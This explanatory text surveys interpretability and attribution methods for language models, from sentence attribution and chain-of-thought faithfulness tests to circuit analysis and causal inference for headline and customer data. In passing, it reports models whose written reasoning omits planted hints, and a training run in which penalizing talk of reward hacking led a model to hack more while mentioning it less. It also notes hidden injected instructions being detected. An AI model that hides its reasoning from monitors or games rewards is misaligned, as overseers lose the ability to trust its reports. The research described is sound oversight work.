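For a long document, scores for whole sentences are usually more useful than scores for tokens. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) computes sentence scores in much the same way as LIME. It removes whole sentences instead of words from copies of the document, then fits a linear model that predicts how probable the language model's original statement is, on a logit scale. Because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences, the fitting procedure can push most of the scores to zero, which keeps the number of copies low. In one example, 32 copies were enough for a 98-sentence text about Antarctica, and two sentences accounted for most of the answer.

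To explain one statement in the middle of an answer, ContextCite keeps the earlier part of the answer fixed and measures how the prompt affects the statement as a whole.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested whether removing the top-scoring sentences made the model's statements less probable, and whether the scores predicted the effect of removing random sets of sentences. On two question-answering datasets and one of news summaries, ContextCite with 32 copies did as well as or better than attention weights, gradient norms, leave-one-out and a measure of similarity in meaning. Attention weights did nearly as well as ContextCite for Llama-3-8B but did badly for Phi-3-mini, another small model. In a separate test, they hid instructions in the documents to manipulate the model's answers, and ContextCite ranked the hidden instruction first more than 95% of the time.

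The citations that many AI products show are supposed to support a statement, whereas ContextCite's scores are meant to show which parts of the document caused the model to make it. If a model misreads a sentence and reports a wrong figure, a citation tool may find nothing, because nothing in the document supports the figure, but ContextCite should give the misread sentence a high score. If the model took the figure from memory, no sentence should get a high score.

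But low scores throughout the document can also mean that the model copied the figure from an earlier part of its own answer. ContextCite can't distinguish this from memory, because it never varies that part.

### Passing credit back through the answer

*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) deals with this by giving credit to the model's earlier sentences and then passing that credit back to whatever influenced them. Its method, CAGE, can use any attribution method to score how much each generated sentence depends on every earlier sentence in the prompt and the answer. CAGE then sets negative scores to zero and scales the rest to add up to 1 for each generated sentence.

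Suppose that the last sentence of a summary gets 20% of its credit from sentence A of the document and 80% from the summary's previous sentence. That sentence in turn gets 10% from A and 90% from sentence B. Passing the 80% back gives

$$A: 0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.28, \qquad B: 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.72$$

A method that counts only direct influence on the last sentence would give B nothing. For longer answers, CAGE puts all the direct scores in a matrix $M$ and adds up the paths of every length:

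$$M + M^2 + M^3 + \dots = M(I - M)^{-1}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix.

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE with five attribution methods on four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. One test used arithmetic word problems with irrelevant sentences mixed in. They counted a relevant sentence as covered if its share of the credit was within 50% of an equal share. CAGE covered more of the relevant sentences than direct scores did in 17 of 20 comparisons, with an average improvement of 40%. The gains came mostly from methods that remove or replace sentences. Coverage rose from 19% to 44% with one of these methods on Qwen 3 4B, but stayed at about 15% with integrated gradients on Llama 3 8B. The highest coverage in any comparison was 64%, so CAGE still gave many relevant sentences too much or too little credit.

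Coverage is based on the assumption that a model should use every relevant sentence about equally, but the model may not have reached its answer that way. The deletion tests are better evidence of faithfulness. In every comparison on three datasets, removing the sentences that CAGE ranked highest lowered the probability of the original output faster than removing those that direct scores ranked highest.

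CAGE has two drawbacks for tracing a wrong figure. It drops negative scores, so it can't show that a sentence in the document counted against the figure. It also makes the credit for each generated sentence add up to 1, so even if the model took the figure from memory, CAGE distributes all the credit among the prompt's sentences. ContextCite can give every sentence a score near zero, so it makes sense to use both.

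Researchers have since applied the same idea to other kinds of output. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) adds up direct and indirect paths for models that read both images and text. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) scores each step of a model's written reasoning by how much it depends on earlier steps, without access to the model's internals.

The problem is worse in long conversations, where a model may restate a figure several times. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) describes a customer-service conversation in which the model promised that travel insurance would cover a full refund. A single round of attribution gave the highest score to a message that confirmed the cancellation but didn't mention insurance. The promise depended on the customer's health reason and on an insurance field in the booking record, which the model had combined in an earlier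 message.

The program traces each message to the earlier messages it depends on, then traces those, until it reaches something the model didn't write. In conversations with airline and retail customers, this raised the average share of original sources found with the two best attribution methods from 18% to 87%. Language models produced the reference answers, and people checked only some of them. The figures therefore measure agreement with careful annotations, not with what happened inside the model that wrote the messages.

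### Where did the wrong figure come from?

Suppose a company's report gives its revenue as $41 million and its costs as $47 million. A model's summary includes the sentence "Revenue reached $47 million" and ends with "The company hopes to build on its $47 million in revenue." A practitioner wants to know whether the error came from the report or from the model's own text, and starts with the "47" in the last sentence.

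In the local next-token setting, most of the credit will probably go to the "$47 million" earlier in the summary. That would correctly describe the last step, because the model could copy the figure from there. But concluding that the report had nothing to do with the error would be the self-attribution fallacy. Nguyen describes a similar case, in which a practitioner explains an invented fact in a summary and wrongly concludes that the source document played no part.

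Nguyen keeps the summary so far fixed and gives credit only to the document. This is the right setting, but for the last "47" it may give the document almost no credit, since the model can still copy the earlier "47". The practitioner should therefore apply it to the first "47" in anything the model wrote, including any written reasoning before the summary. There, the practitioner can ask a contrastive question, such as which sentences in the document favoured "47" over "41" after "Revenue reached $".

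Which logits to compare depends on how the model splits numbers into tokens. If "47" and "41" are single tokens, the practitioner can compare their logits directly. If the model writes one digit at a time, the first token is "4" in both cases, so the practitioner has to keep the "4" fixed and compare the logits of "7" and "1".

Different results call for different repairs:

| Result | Likely origin | Repair |
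|---|---|---|
| The sentence about costs favours the first "47" | The model misread the report | Label the figures more clearly, or give the model only the relevant passage |
| The report has little effect on a later "47", but an earlier "47" in the model's text does | The model repeated its own error | Check figures as the model writes them, and correct the first one before it continues |
| Neither the report nor the model's earlier text has much effect | The model's memory, or a guess | Tell the model to use only the report, and check every figure against it |

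The first two results can both be true of the same summary, because the last "47" came from the model's own text and the first came from the report. Correcting the first "47" would probably fix both sentences, but correcting only the last would leave the first one wrong.

The third result is harder to establish because it rests on not finding anything. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) offer more direct evidence by training a simple classifier to tell from a model's internal activity whether an answer came mainly from the supplied text or from memory. The classifier reached an F1 score of up to 0.96 on three open models. It doesn't show whether the answer is right, since a model can use the supplied text and still misread it.

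Finding the source of the error doesn't reveal the right figure either. The sentence about costs explains the "47", but the evidence for "41" is in a different sentence. In Tang and colleagues' tests on statements with wrong values, their program, using attention weights, had an F1 score of 0.66 for finding the source of the error and 0.28 for finding the evidence for the right answer. When they replaced 19 of the wrong values with the right ones and ran the attribution again, a single round found the direct evidence with a score of 0.90. So a practitioner who wants the supporting sentence should correct the figure before running the attribution.

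### Checking the answer by rewriting

Before making a repair, the practitioner can test the explanation with two edits. In the first, they change the costs in the report from $47 million to $52 million and have the model write a new summary. If the new summary gives revenue as $52 million, the model is misreading the costs. In the second, they leave the report unchanged, change the first "47" in the summary to "52" and have the model continue from there. If the last sentence then gives $52 million, the model is copying its own text.

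After editing the input, a practitioner can measure how probable the original summary still is or have the model write a new one. Nguyen recommends measuring the original summary's probability to check span-level scores, because those scores describe that summary. But a repair takes effect through new summaries, so having the model write again is the better test for choosing a repair. The practitioner should generate several summaries, because the wording varies between attempts, and should also change an unrelated figure as a control.

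Sampling several answers is also useful because answers with similar meanings can depend on different features inside the model. Cho, Roh and Kim (2026) found this in *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms* by sampling many answers to the same question. The model may take "47" from the sentence about costs in one summary and from a table in another, so an explanation of the first summary would miss the table.

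These edits also work for commercial models that return only text. ContextCite doesn't, because it needs the probability of a given statement. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) avoid this requirement in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*. They train a separate model on a language model's prompts and responses to estimate which prompt sentences influenced a given response sentence. They describe the result as observational, not causal. It could suggest which sentence of the report to edit first, but we would still have to edit that sentence to find out whether it produced the wrong figure.

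## Is it better to ask the model, or to look inside it?

A practitioner who finds a wrong figure in a summary could ask the model where it came from. A self-explanation, the model's own statement of what it relied on, requires no access to the weights and can name cues that highlighting can't show, such as sentence length. Someone with the weights can instead trace a cue through the model's layers and find the parts that respond to it. Both approaches are good ways to form hypotheses about what the model relied on, but neither is reliable enough to replace editing the text and running the model again.

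### Planting a hint and reading the reasons

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, the chain of thought, may leave out whatever decided the answer. The usual way to check is to add a hint to a question, keep only the cases where the answer changes to the hinted one, and see whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint:

$$\text{acknowledgment rate} = \frac{\text{changed answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint}}{\text{answers that changed to the hinted one}}$$

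If a hint changes 40 answers out of 100, and the reasoning acknowledges it in 10 of those 40 cases, the rate is 25%.

Turpin and colleagues used hints of this kind in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, the right answer to every worked example in the prompt was (A). In another, the prompt suggested an answer. Both hints influenced the models, but the models' explanations hardly ever mentioned them.

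Chen and colleagues repeated the test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), with models trained to work through problems at length. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did 39% of the time. The reasoning tended to be longer when it left out the hint, so a long, careful-looking explanation may still be incomplete.

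In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) extended the test to 12 open models, which answered 498 multiple-choice questions with and without hints pointing to a wrong answer. The table gives two estimates of how often the reasoning acknowledged each hint.

| Hint | Answers changed | Acknowledged, strict judge | Acknowledged, phrase search first |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
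| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains an answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorized access | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The strict estimate used another language model to judge whether the reasoning had depended on the hint. The other method searched for telltale phrases, counted any match as an acknowledgment, and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of three models. For the professor's opinion, the two estimates differ by 43 points. The models often seem to have mentioned the professor but presented the answer as their own conclusion. Similarly, reasoning that mentions a review's "7/10" shows that the model registered the rating, but not that the rating decided the label.

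Rates for individual models ranged from 40% to 90% under the strict judge, and larger models did not consistently do better. DeepSeek-R1 reached 75%, almost twice the figure from Chen and colleagues. To explain the difference, Young suggests that the hints were more explicit, and that the model may have changed and the judge may have been more lenient. Rates from different studies are therefore not comparable, so a developer can't look up how reliably a model reports the cues it uses.

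Like UNMASK's edits, the test lacks a control. Young treats every switch to the hinted answer as caused by the hint. The hint about an earlier conversation changed only about 11% of answers. If an irrelevant sentence would have moved 2% of answers to the same option, almost a fifth of those changes had nothing to do with the hint, and the model was right not to mention the hint in those cases. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this problem by using open-ended questions that the model gets right without the hint. A model is unlikely to give a particular wrong answer by chance when it has no options to choose from.

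It also matters which text people read, because the final answers leave out most of the acknowledgments found in the reasoning. A rough keyword search found signs of the hint in about 87% of the reasoning but only 29% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young calls this suppression, but the prompt asked the models to select one answer, so there may have been little reason to explain the choice.

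### Cues that need no reasoning

Written reasoning is more dependable when the model needs it to reach the answer. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) compares simple hints, which state the answer, with complex hints, which require a calculation to get it. The model generally has to write out that calculation, so a reader can see it. The study extends this finding from earlier work to eleven models. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites other evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well, but it also cites work showing that models can keep writing long after they have settled on an answer.

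A model can interpret a rating of "4/10" as negative without writing out any steps, so its written reasoning can easily cover the acting and the plot but omit the score. The same is true of most surface cues.

Most of these tests also use hints that point to a wrong answer, whereas a typed rating nearly always points to the right one. Models may acknowledge these two kinds of hint at different rates. Young cites an experiment on 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If other models behave similarly, the published rates overstate how often a model would mention a rating.

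Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that give the same answer to two contradictory questions and support it with different arguments. For example, a model might say yes when asked whether headline A will get more clicks than headline B, and yes again with the headlines swapped. If it cites A's numeral the first time and B's emotional wording the second, at least one of the explanations is incomplete, because something else made it say yes both times. The study found that reasoning models were more faithful than others, but still not entirely faithful. Asking the question both ways is an easy check that works on any model.

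### Penalizing what the model writes

A developer who reads about a shortcut in a model's reasoning may want to train the model not to write about shortcuts. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe a Google training run in which a penalty for reward hacking (taking shortcuts to get a high score without doing the task properly) accidentally applied to the written reasoning.

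Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from the model's safety documentation. During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning. But solutions with the characteristics of a hack became 26% more common, and the share of hacks the model used without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose a sample had 100 hacks at the start and the number rose by the same 26%, to 126. The silent ones would have increased from 11 to 46, while the openly discussed ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Someone monitoring the run by counting suspicious words would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half, although it had grown.

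This was a small run and not part of any production model. But in a comparable run where training no longer had access to the reasoning, the amount of talk about hacking stayed about the same, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. Similarly, a review classifier penalized for mentioning ratings might stop mentioning them but keep using them.

To apply the hint test to ratings, a developer can take reviews where changing "7/10" to "4/10" flips the model's label, and count how often the reasoning for the new label acknowledges the rating. If it usually does, the reasoning is probably a good place to look for other simple cues, though the model may still use cues that its reasoning leaves out. If it rarely does, the developer has to find other cues another way.

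### Following an actor's name through GPT-2

Looking inside the model avoids relying on its own explanation. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens planted actors' names in short extracts from IMDB reviews and trained GPT-2 to classify them. One name, such as Morgan Freeman, appeared only in positive training reviews, and another, such as Adam Sandler, only in negative ones.

The names were in 0.3% of the training reviews, but they had a large effect. When a positive test review contained the "negative" name in place of the original one, accuracy fell from 84% to 54%. When a negative review contained the "positive" name, it fell from 70% to 33%. The average drop was 33 percentage points. When the names were in 1% of the training reviews, the drop was 72 points, and GPT-2 got nearly all of these test reviews wrong.

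To find the parts of GPT-2 responsible, Eshuijs and colleagues used a technique called path patching, which is an edit test on the inside of the model:

1. Run the model on a review with the planted name.
2. Run it on the same review with a neutral name of the same length in tokens, and store the output of each component.
3. Run the first review again, but replace one component's output with the stored one.

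If step 3 substantially changes the difference between the logits of the two labels, that component carries part of the name's effect.

The most important components were attention heads near the end of the network. Each head uses its own attention weights to copy information from one position to another. Head 2 in layer 11 had the largest effect, followed by heads 10 and 6 in layer 10. The first layer turns the name into information about the actor, and these heads then copy the parts relevant to the label to the position where GPT-2 makes its prediction.

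To measure how much of the effect this route explains, the researchers ran reviews with a neutral name and inserted the values for the "negative" name only along this route. In positive reviews, the name lowered accuracy by 19.5 points and the inserted values lowered it by 11, or 57% of the full effect. In negative reviews, where the name helps, the inserted values reproduced 69% of the effect. The rest must come through other parts of the model.

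When the researchers trained GPT-2 again with other names or frequencies, late attention heads still carried the effect, but not always the same ones. The rarer the names were in training, the more components were involved. A weak cue may therefore be harder to locate inside a model than a strong one.

### Scores from the attention heads

Eshuijs and colleagues built an attribution method on these findings, called Head-based Token Attribution (HTA). It selects the set $H$ of heads whose output strongly favours one label, and gives token $i$ the score

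$$\text{HTA}_i = \sum_{h \in H} A_{h,i}\, d_h(i)$$

Here $A_{h,i}$ is the weight that head $h$ puts on the token when the model predicts the label. The other factor, $d_h(i)$, is how much the information the head would copy from that token raises one label's logit relative to the other's. Suppose a head divides its attention equally between a name and a comma, so that raw attention weights rank them equally. If the name's information favours "negative" by 4 and the comma's favours neither label, the name's score is 0.5 × 4 = 2 and the comma's is 0.

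In a test with 1,000 positive reviews, HTA and LIME both distinguished planted names from neutral ones better than integrated gradients did. HTA also left a wider gap between the two groups of scores, which makes it easier to choose a cutoff. HTA needs only one forward pass, while LIME needs at least a thousand.

The researchers also tried HTA on reviews without planted names. In a negative review that contained "4/10", it gave its highest score to the "10", while LIME and integrated gradients scored the rating as unimportant. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so it can't identify the "4" as a low rating until it reaches the "10". HTA seems to give its highest score to the token where GPT-2 combines the information, which isn't necessarily the token that a developer would have to edit to change the prediction. Similarly, if GPT-2 combines the information from a whole sentence at the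 final full stop, the full stop may get a misleadingly high score. The researchers did not edit the "4/10", so it is unclear which method was right about its importance.

Knowing which heads carry a cue can suggest how to reduce the model's reliance on it. When the researchers switched off the selected heads, without retraining the model, the average accuracy loss from misleading names fell from 30 points to 6, and accuracy on reviews with the original names hardly changed. But names are an easy case, because a good classifier should ignore them. Heads that carry a rating might also carry legitimate information about sentiment, so switching them off could do more damage.

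### Why a model thought 9.11 was larger than 9.8

A number can also mislead a model because of what the model associates with it. In 2024, Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, investigated why a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters ranked 9.11 above 9.8. The researchers found that some of the neurons active on the question usually responded to Bible verses, and others to the September 11 attacks. Verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8, and September 11 comes after September 8, so either association favours the wrong answer. When the researchers suppressed neurons of this kind, the model answered correctly.

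Highlighting the input would not have revealed this. A perfectly faithful method would have highlighted "9.8" and "9.11", as anyone would expect, but the problem was how the model interpreted them. A developer might have guessed that the model was comparing 11 with 8 as whole numbers, but would be unlikely to think of a connection to the Bible.

Neuron labels still require caution. Researchers usually label a neuron by reading the texts that activate it most, and a neuron that responds to Bible verses may respond to numbered sections of all kinds. Suppressing the neuron shows that its activity contributed to the mistake, but not that the label describes everything it does. Developers can also test the explanation by asking the model to compare pairs such as 1347.8 and 1347.11, which can't be verses or dates. If the explanation is right, the model should make fewer mistakes on these pairs.

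### Importance and direction

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers also use sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to express a model's internal activity at any moment as a combination of a few features from a long list. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognizable thing, such as praise or a sports score.

Researchers have to choose which of thousands of features to examine, and attribution methods can score features as they score words. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested whether these scores predict the effect of changing a feature. They used GPT-2, a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features, and the short film-review sentences in SST2.

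They first trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a sentence's sentiment from the features, and used SHAP and other methods to score each feature's contribution to its output. They then strengthened 116 features one at a time inside GPT-2 and measured how much this changed the next-word logit for "wonderful" relative to the one for "awful". In the table, "Importance" is the rank correlation between the size of the scores and the size of the effects, and "Direction" takes the signs into account.

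| Scores | Importance | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, linear probe | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| Weights of the linear probe | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| SHAP, neural-network probe | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Integrated gradients, neural-network probe | 0.28 | −0.05 |

Only the correlations of 0.26 or more were statistically significant. SHAP roughly indicated which features mattered but not whether strengthening one would favour "wonderful" or "awful", while the linear probe's weights indicated the direction but not which features mattered.

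The failure on direction comes at least partly from averaging. For a linear probe, a feature's SHAP score in one sentence is its weight $w_j$ times the difference between its activation $x_j$ and its average $\mu_j$ in a set of reference sentences. The scores in the table are averages over 2,000 sentences, so they equal

$$\Phi_j = w_j \,(\bar{x}_j - \mu_j)$$

where $\bar{x}_j$ is the average activation in those sentences. The reference sentences came from the same dataset, so the two averages should be nearly the same, and the sign of their difference is mostly luck. Suppose a feature has a weight of 2 and an average activation of 1.1. With a reference average of 1.0 its score is 0.2, and with 1.2 it is −0.2, although strengthening the feature raises the probe's output in both cases.

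Scores for individual sentences don't have this problem, and they did better on direction. Among the features active in a sentence, their correlation with the effect of removing a feature was 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the neural network, compared with −0.31 and −0.44 for the averaged scores, though even 0.14 is very weak. On importance, the averaged scores did better for the neural network (0.37 against 0.08). So a developer who wants to know whether a feature pushed a particular review towards "positive" shouldn't use an average over many reviews or put much trust in the individual score.

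The methods agreed much better with each other than with the interventions. For the neural-network probe, the correlations between SHAP, integrated gradients and a simpler gradient method ranged from 0.42 to 0.80. Agreement between methods is therefore poor evidence that they describe the model accurately.

These results don't quite show that SHAP is unfaithful, because SHAP explained the probe, while the interventions measured GPT-2's next word. SHAP could have described the probe perfectly and still failed this test if GPT-2 uses the features differently from the probe. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this comparison because people usually care about the language model.

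In another experiment, they made edits with a known effect, either adding a clause expressing sentiment to a neutral sentence or deleting the only sentiment word from a sentence. They then measured the probability that the scores ranked a changed feature above an unchanged one, where guessing gives 0.5. SHAP reached 0.79 for additions but only 0.52 for deletions, even though GPT-2's output moved in the expected direction for 77% of the deletions. Xie and Al-Moubayed suspect that each deletion changes many features slightly. Scores for internal features may therefore miss absent cues, as word highlighting does.

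### Models designed to be explained

All the methods so far try to explain a model that nobody trained to be explainable. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Guide Labs argues that this makes the methods unreliable, and that developers should build explanations into the model. The team includes Julius Adebayo, who led the study of planted signals in X-rays and dog photos. In August 2026, Guide Labs described Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model that can attribute its output to input tokens, named concepts and similar training texts.

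An input token's score is how much the output's logit drops when a mask replaces that token. This is leave-one-out attribution with a baseline familiar to the model, because Steerling-8B learned to write by filling in masked text. Redundant cues still get a score of zero, because masking one leaves the others in place.

For concepts, Guide Labs inserted a module between the main network and the output layer. It makes the logit of every output token $y$ an exact sum:

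$$\ell_y = \sum_c \phi_c(y) + \rho(y)$$

where $\phi_c(y)$ is the contribution of concept $c$ and $\rho(y)$ is whatever the concepts don't account for. If a logit of 5 consists of 3 from "praise", 1.5 from "cinema" and 0.5 from the remainder, removing "praise" from the sum lowers the logit to exactly 2. Users can also strengthen or weaken a concept to change what the model writes. To train the module, Guide Labs built a library of over 33,000 concepts and used it to label more than a trillion tokens of text.

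The exactness applies only to this last step. An ordinary network with many layers computes how active each concept is, and Guide Labs does not claim that people can understand all of it. The concept names can also be incomplete. A concept labelled "sports" might also carry information about gender, so its score would be numerically right but its label misleading. If the library has no concept for numerical ratings, their influence has to show up under other concepts or in the remainder. The attribution to training data shows even less, because it finds texts that the model represents similarly, not necessarily ones that caused the output.

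The concept module seems to reduce performance only slightly. Steerling-8B's average benchmark score is within about 10% of the scores of open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much computing power for training. This comparison can't separate the effect of the module from the effect of less training. Guide Labs has better evidence from smaller models, which it trained with and without the module over a thousandfold range of computing power. The module made training slightly less efficient, but this loss did not grow with scale. The module accounts for 4% of the parameters in Steerling-8B, and Guide Labs expects it to account for less than 1% in the largest models.

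To get these exact sums, a team would have to replace its existing classifier, and Steerling-8B is far smaller than the leading commercial models. But a team that is adapting a model to its own reviews can still get the same familiar baseline by masking random words during that further training.

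## Should a product team act on the features a model relies on?

Suppose a publisher trains a model to predict click rates from headlines. Attribution scores show that the model relies on numerals, and edit tests confirm it. Even a perfectly faithful explanation of the model doesn't show how readers would respond if the publisher asked its writers to use more numerals.

### Numerals that predict clicks without causing them

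Imagine the publisher has 10,000 past headlines, each shown to the same number of readers. Half are for practical guides and have a click rate of 4%, and half are for news stories and have a click rate of 2%. Writers put numerals in 80% of the guide headlines and 20% of the news headlines. The numerals themselves have no effect on readers in this example.

| | Guides | News | All headlines |
|---|---|---|---|
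| With a numeral | 4,000 at 4% | 1,000 at 2% | 5,000 at 3.6% |
| Without a numeral | 1,000 at 4% | 4,000 at 2% | 5,000 at 2.4% |

A model whose only input is whether a headline has a numeral should predict 3.6% for headlines with one and 2.4% for headlines without, because no other predictions would be more accurate. Deleting the numeral lowers the prediction by 1.2 percentage points, so a leave-one-out score of 1.2 is perfectly faithful. A Shapley value of 0.6, the gap between 3.6% and the average prediction of 3%, is also perfectly faithful.

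An editor who acts on these scores adds numerals to the 5,000 headlines that lack them. The model predicts that the average click rate will rise by a fifth, from 3% to 3.6%. But readers click as often as before, because guides still get 4% and news still gets 2%. The edits also make the model less accurate, because a numeral no longer indicates that the article is probably a guide. The model now predicts 3.6% for every headline, although the average is still 3%.

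Article type is the confounder. Comparing guides only with guides, and news only with news, would show that numerals make no difference.

A model given the whole headline can often infer the type of article from the other words, but this only partly solves the problem. Suppose it identifies the type correctly 90% of the time and its mistakes are unrelated to numerals. Among the headlines it classifies as guides, those with numerals get about 3.9% and those without get about 3.4%. The gap is the same size among the headlines it classifies as news. Almost half of the misleading 1.2-point gap therefore remains, so numerals still help the model predict.

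### Bug reports, discounts and advertising

In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues show the same thing happening with customer data from a simulated subscription business. One of the colleagues, Scott Lundberg, co-wrote the paper that introduced SHAP. The team simulated 10,000 customers, trained a model to predict who would renew, and explained it with SHAP. Because they had written the simulation, they could also set a feature to any value for every customer, rerun the simulation and measure the true effect on renewals.

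| Feature | What the model learned | True effect on renewals | Reason for the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs reported | More reports, more renewals | None, though encountering bugs reduces renewals | Customers who need the product use it more and report more bugs |
| Discount | Bigger discount, fewer renewals | Small increase | Sales staff offer bigger discounts to customers who seem uninterested |
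| Advertising spending | More spending, more renewals | None | Spending follows usage and recent upgrades, which do affect renewals |
| Regional economy | Better economy, more renewals | Increase | The economy is unrelated to the other features |

The model's results were misleading for its three most important features, which were discounts, advertising and bug reports. Dillon and colleagues imagine telling the head of engineering to introduce more bugs. Nobody would do that, but the advertising result is more dangerous because it looks plausible. A company could easily increase its advertising budget and discover the mistake only when renewals failed to rise.

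Bug reports and discounts mislead because they are confounded by how much a customer needs the product, which the company hasn't measured. The company has measured everything that influences advertising spending, but this feature misleads because it is redundant. It summarises usage and recent upgrades, and a model that favours simple rules will tend to use one summary instead of two features. Either choice predicts renewals about equally well, but only usage and upgrades affect them.

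None of this is a problem if the company only wants to forecast revenue. Customers who report bugs are more likely to renew, so the model should use that pattern. The forecast stays accurate as long as customers and sales staff behave as they did before, which is no longer the case once the company changes its discounts or advertising.

One useful check is to group features by how interchangeable they are for predicting the outcome. In the simulation, advertising spending overlapped with usage and upgrades, while the economy overlapped with no other feature. The check covers only measured features, so someone who knows the business still has to think about the unmeasured ones.

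### Explanations in business research

Researchers often read explanations of a model as facts about customers. Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, examined 150 business papers that explained models with SHAP or LIME and found that 42% used those explanations to draw conclusions about the data. One paper concluded that its SHAP scores showed what drives hotel guests' satisfaction, and advised managers to plan their services accordingly.

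Ragodos and colleagues tested whether such conclusions are safe by simulating data in which each feature has a known, constant effect on the outcome. They trained accurate models on the data and checked whether the explanations had the right signs, ranked the features correctly and identified the most important ones. Even with this simple setup, the explanations typically failed to get the signs right, and they got worse as the number of features grew. Some failed even when the features were independent and the model had all the relevant ones, so confounding can't be the only problem.

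Much of the trouble with SHAP comes from what its scores mean. As with the linear probe on GPT-2, a feature's score is its effect times the difference between its value and its average. Suppose each extra word in a headline raises the click rate by 0.1 points, and headlines average 12 words. A nine-word headline then gets a score of −0.3 for length. The score is negative because the headline is shorter than average, so someone who reads the minus sign as "longer headlines get fewer clicks" reverses the actual effect.

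Dividing the score by that difference recovers the effect, and Ragodos and colleagues found that this brought SHAP closer to the truth. It can't work well for values near the average, though, because the difference there is almost zero. Averaging the explanations of several accurate models also showed promise, but combining SHAP with LIME did not. They conclude that researchers should use these explanations to propose hypotheses about data, not to confirm them.

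This failure comes partly from misreading the scores. Dillon and colleagues plotted each feature's scores against its values, which made the direction of each pattern clear. A similar plot would show that longer headlines have higher scores. But a better plot doesn't remove confounding. Theirs clearly showed that customers with larger discounts renew less, which is true of the data but a bad basis for decisions about discounts.

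### Adjusting for confounders

If the confounders are in the data, a team can try to remove their influence. Dillon and colleagues recommend double machine learning, which works like this for the invented headlines:

1. **Predict the feature from the confounders.** Knowing only the type of article, the best prediction is an 80% chance of a numeral for a guide and 20% for news. A guide with a numeral is therefore 0.2 above its prediction, and a guide without one is 0.8 below.
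2. **Predict the outcome from the same confounders.** The predictions are 4% for guides and 2% for news. Every headline in the example gets exactly the click rate predicted for its type, so nothing is left over.
3. **Relate the two sets of leftovers.** The leftovers for numerals vary and the leftovers for clicks are all zero, so the estimated effect of numerals is zero.

In the simulated business, the method correctly found no evidence that advertising affected renewals (p = 0.85).

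Double machine learning needs some variation in the feature that the confounders don't explain. If every guide had a numeral and no news story did, the first step would leave no such variation, and no calculation could separate the effect of numerals from the effect of being a guide. The team also has to avoid adjusting for anything that the feature influences. If advertising worked by getting customers to use the product more, adjusting for usage would hide the effect the team was looking for.

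Choosing the confounders is the hard part. In *Causal inference and model explainability tools for retail*, Gupta and Surendran (2025) used the method on a retailer's data from 2019 to 2024 to estimate how unresponsive sellers affect sales. When they adjusted only for negative customer perception, unresponsive sellers appeared to increase sales. When they also adjusted for underperforming products and items out of stock, the estimated effect became negative, as Gupta and Surendran had expected.

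They call the negative sign correct, but no experiment confirmed it. A team that keeps adding confounders until the answer looks right could convince itself of almost any result, so it should choose them before seeing the estimate. One of the confounders, customers' perception of the retailer, is also questionable. Customers may think badly of a retailer because its sellers don't reply, and adjusting for that perception would then remove part of the effect.

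With text, the confounder also may not be recorded as a column in a table. *Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties* proposes TextCause, an algorithm for estimating effects such as how much a positive review increases sales, which uses BERT to adjust for the rest of the text. For headlines, this would help to the extent that the other words indicate the type of article. If they indicate it only 90% of the time, some of the confounding will remain, as in the calculation above.

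This kind of adjustment doesn't work for an unmeasured confounder, such as how much a customer needs the product. Gupta and Surendran point out that handling one requires some randomness in who gets which treatment, either created on purpose or already present in the data. For example, a company could offer similar customers discounts of random sizes. Headlines are convenient to study because publishers have been running randomized experiments on them for years.

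### Testing headlines on readers

Ordinary records of headlines and clicks contain many confounders. Gligorić, Lifchits and colleagues (2023), in *Linguistic effects on news headline success*, mention the topic, the time of publication, the author's skill and following, and the picture next to the headline. Upworthy's tests avoid these because they compare different headlines for the same article at the same time. Analysts can also restrict the comparison to versions with the same picture.

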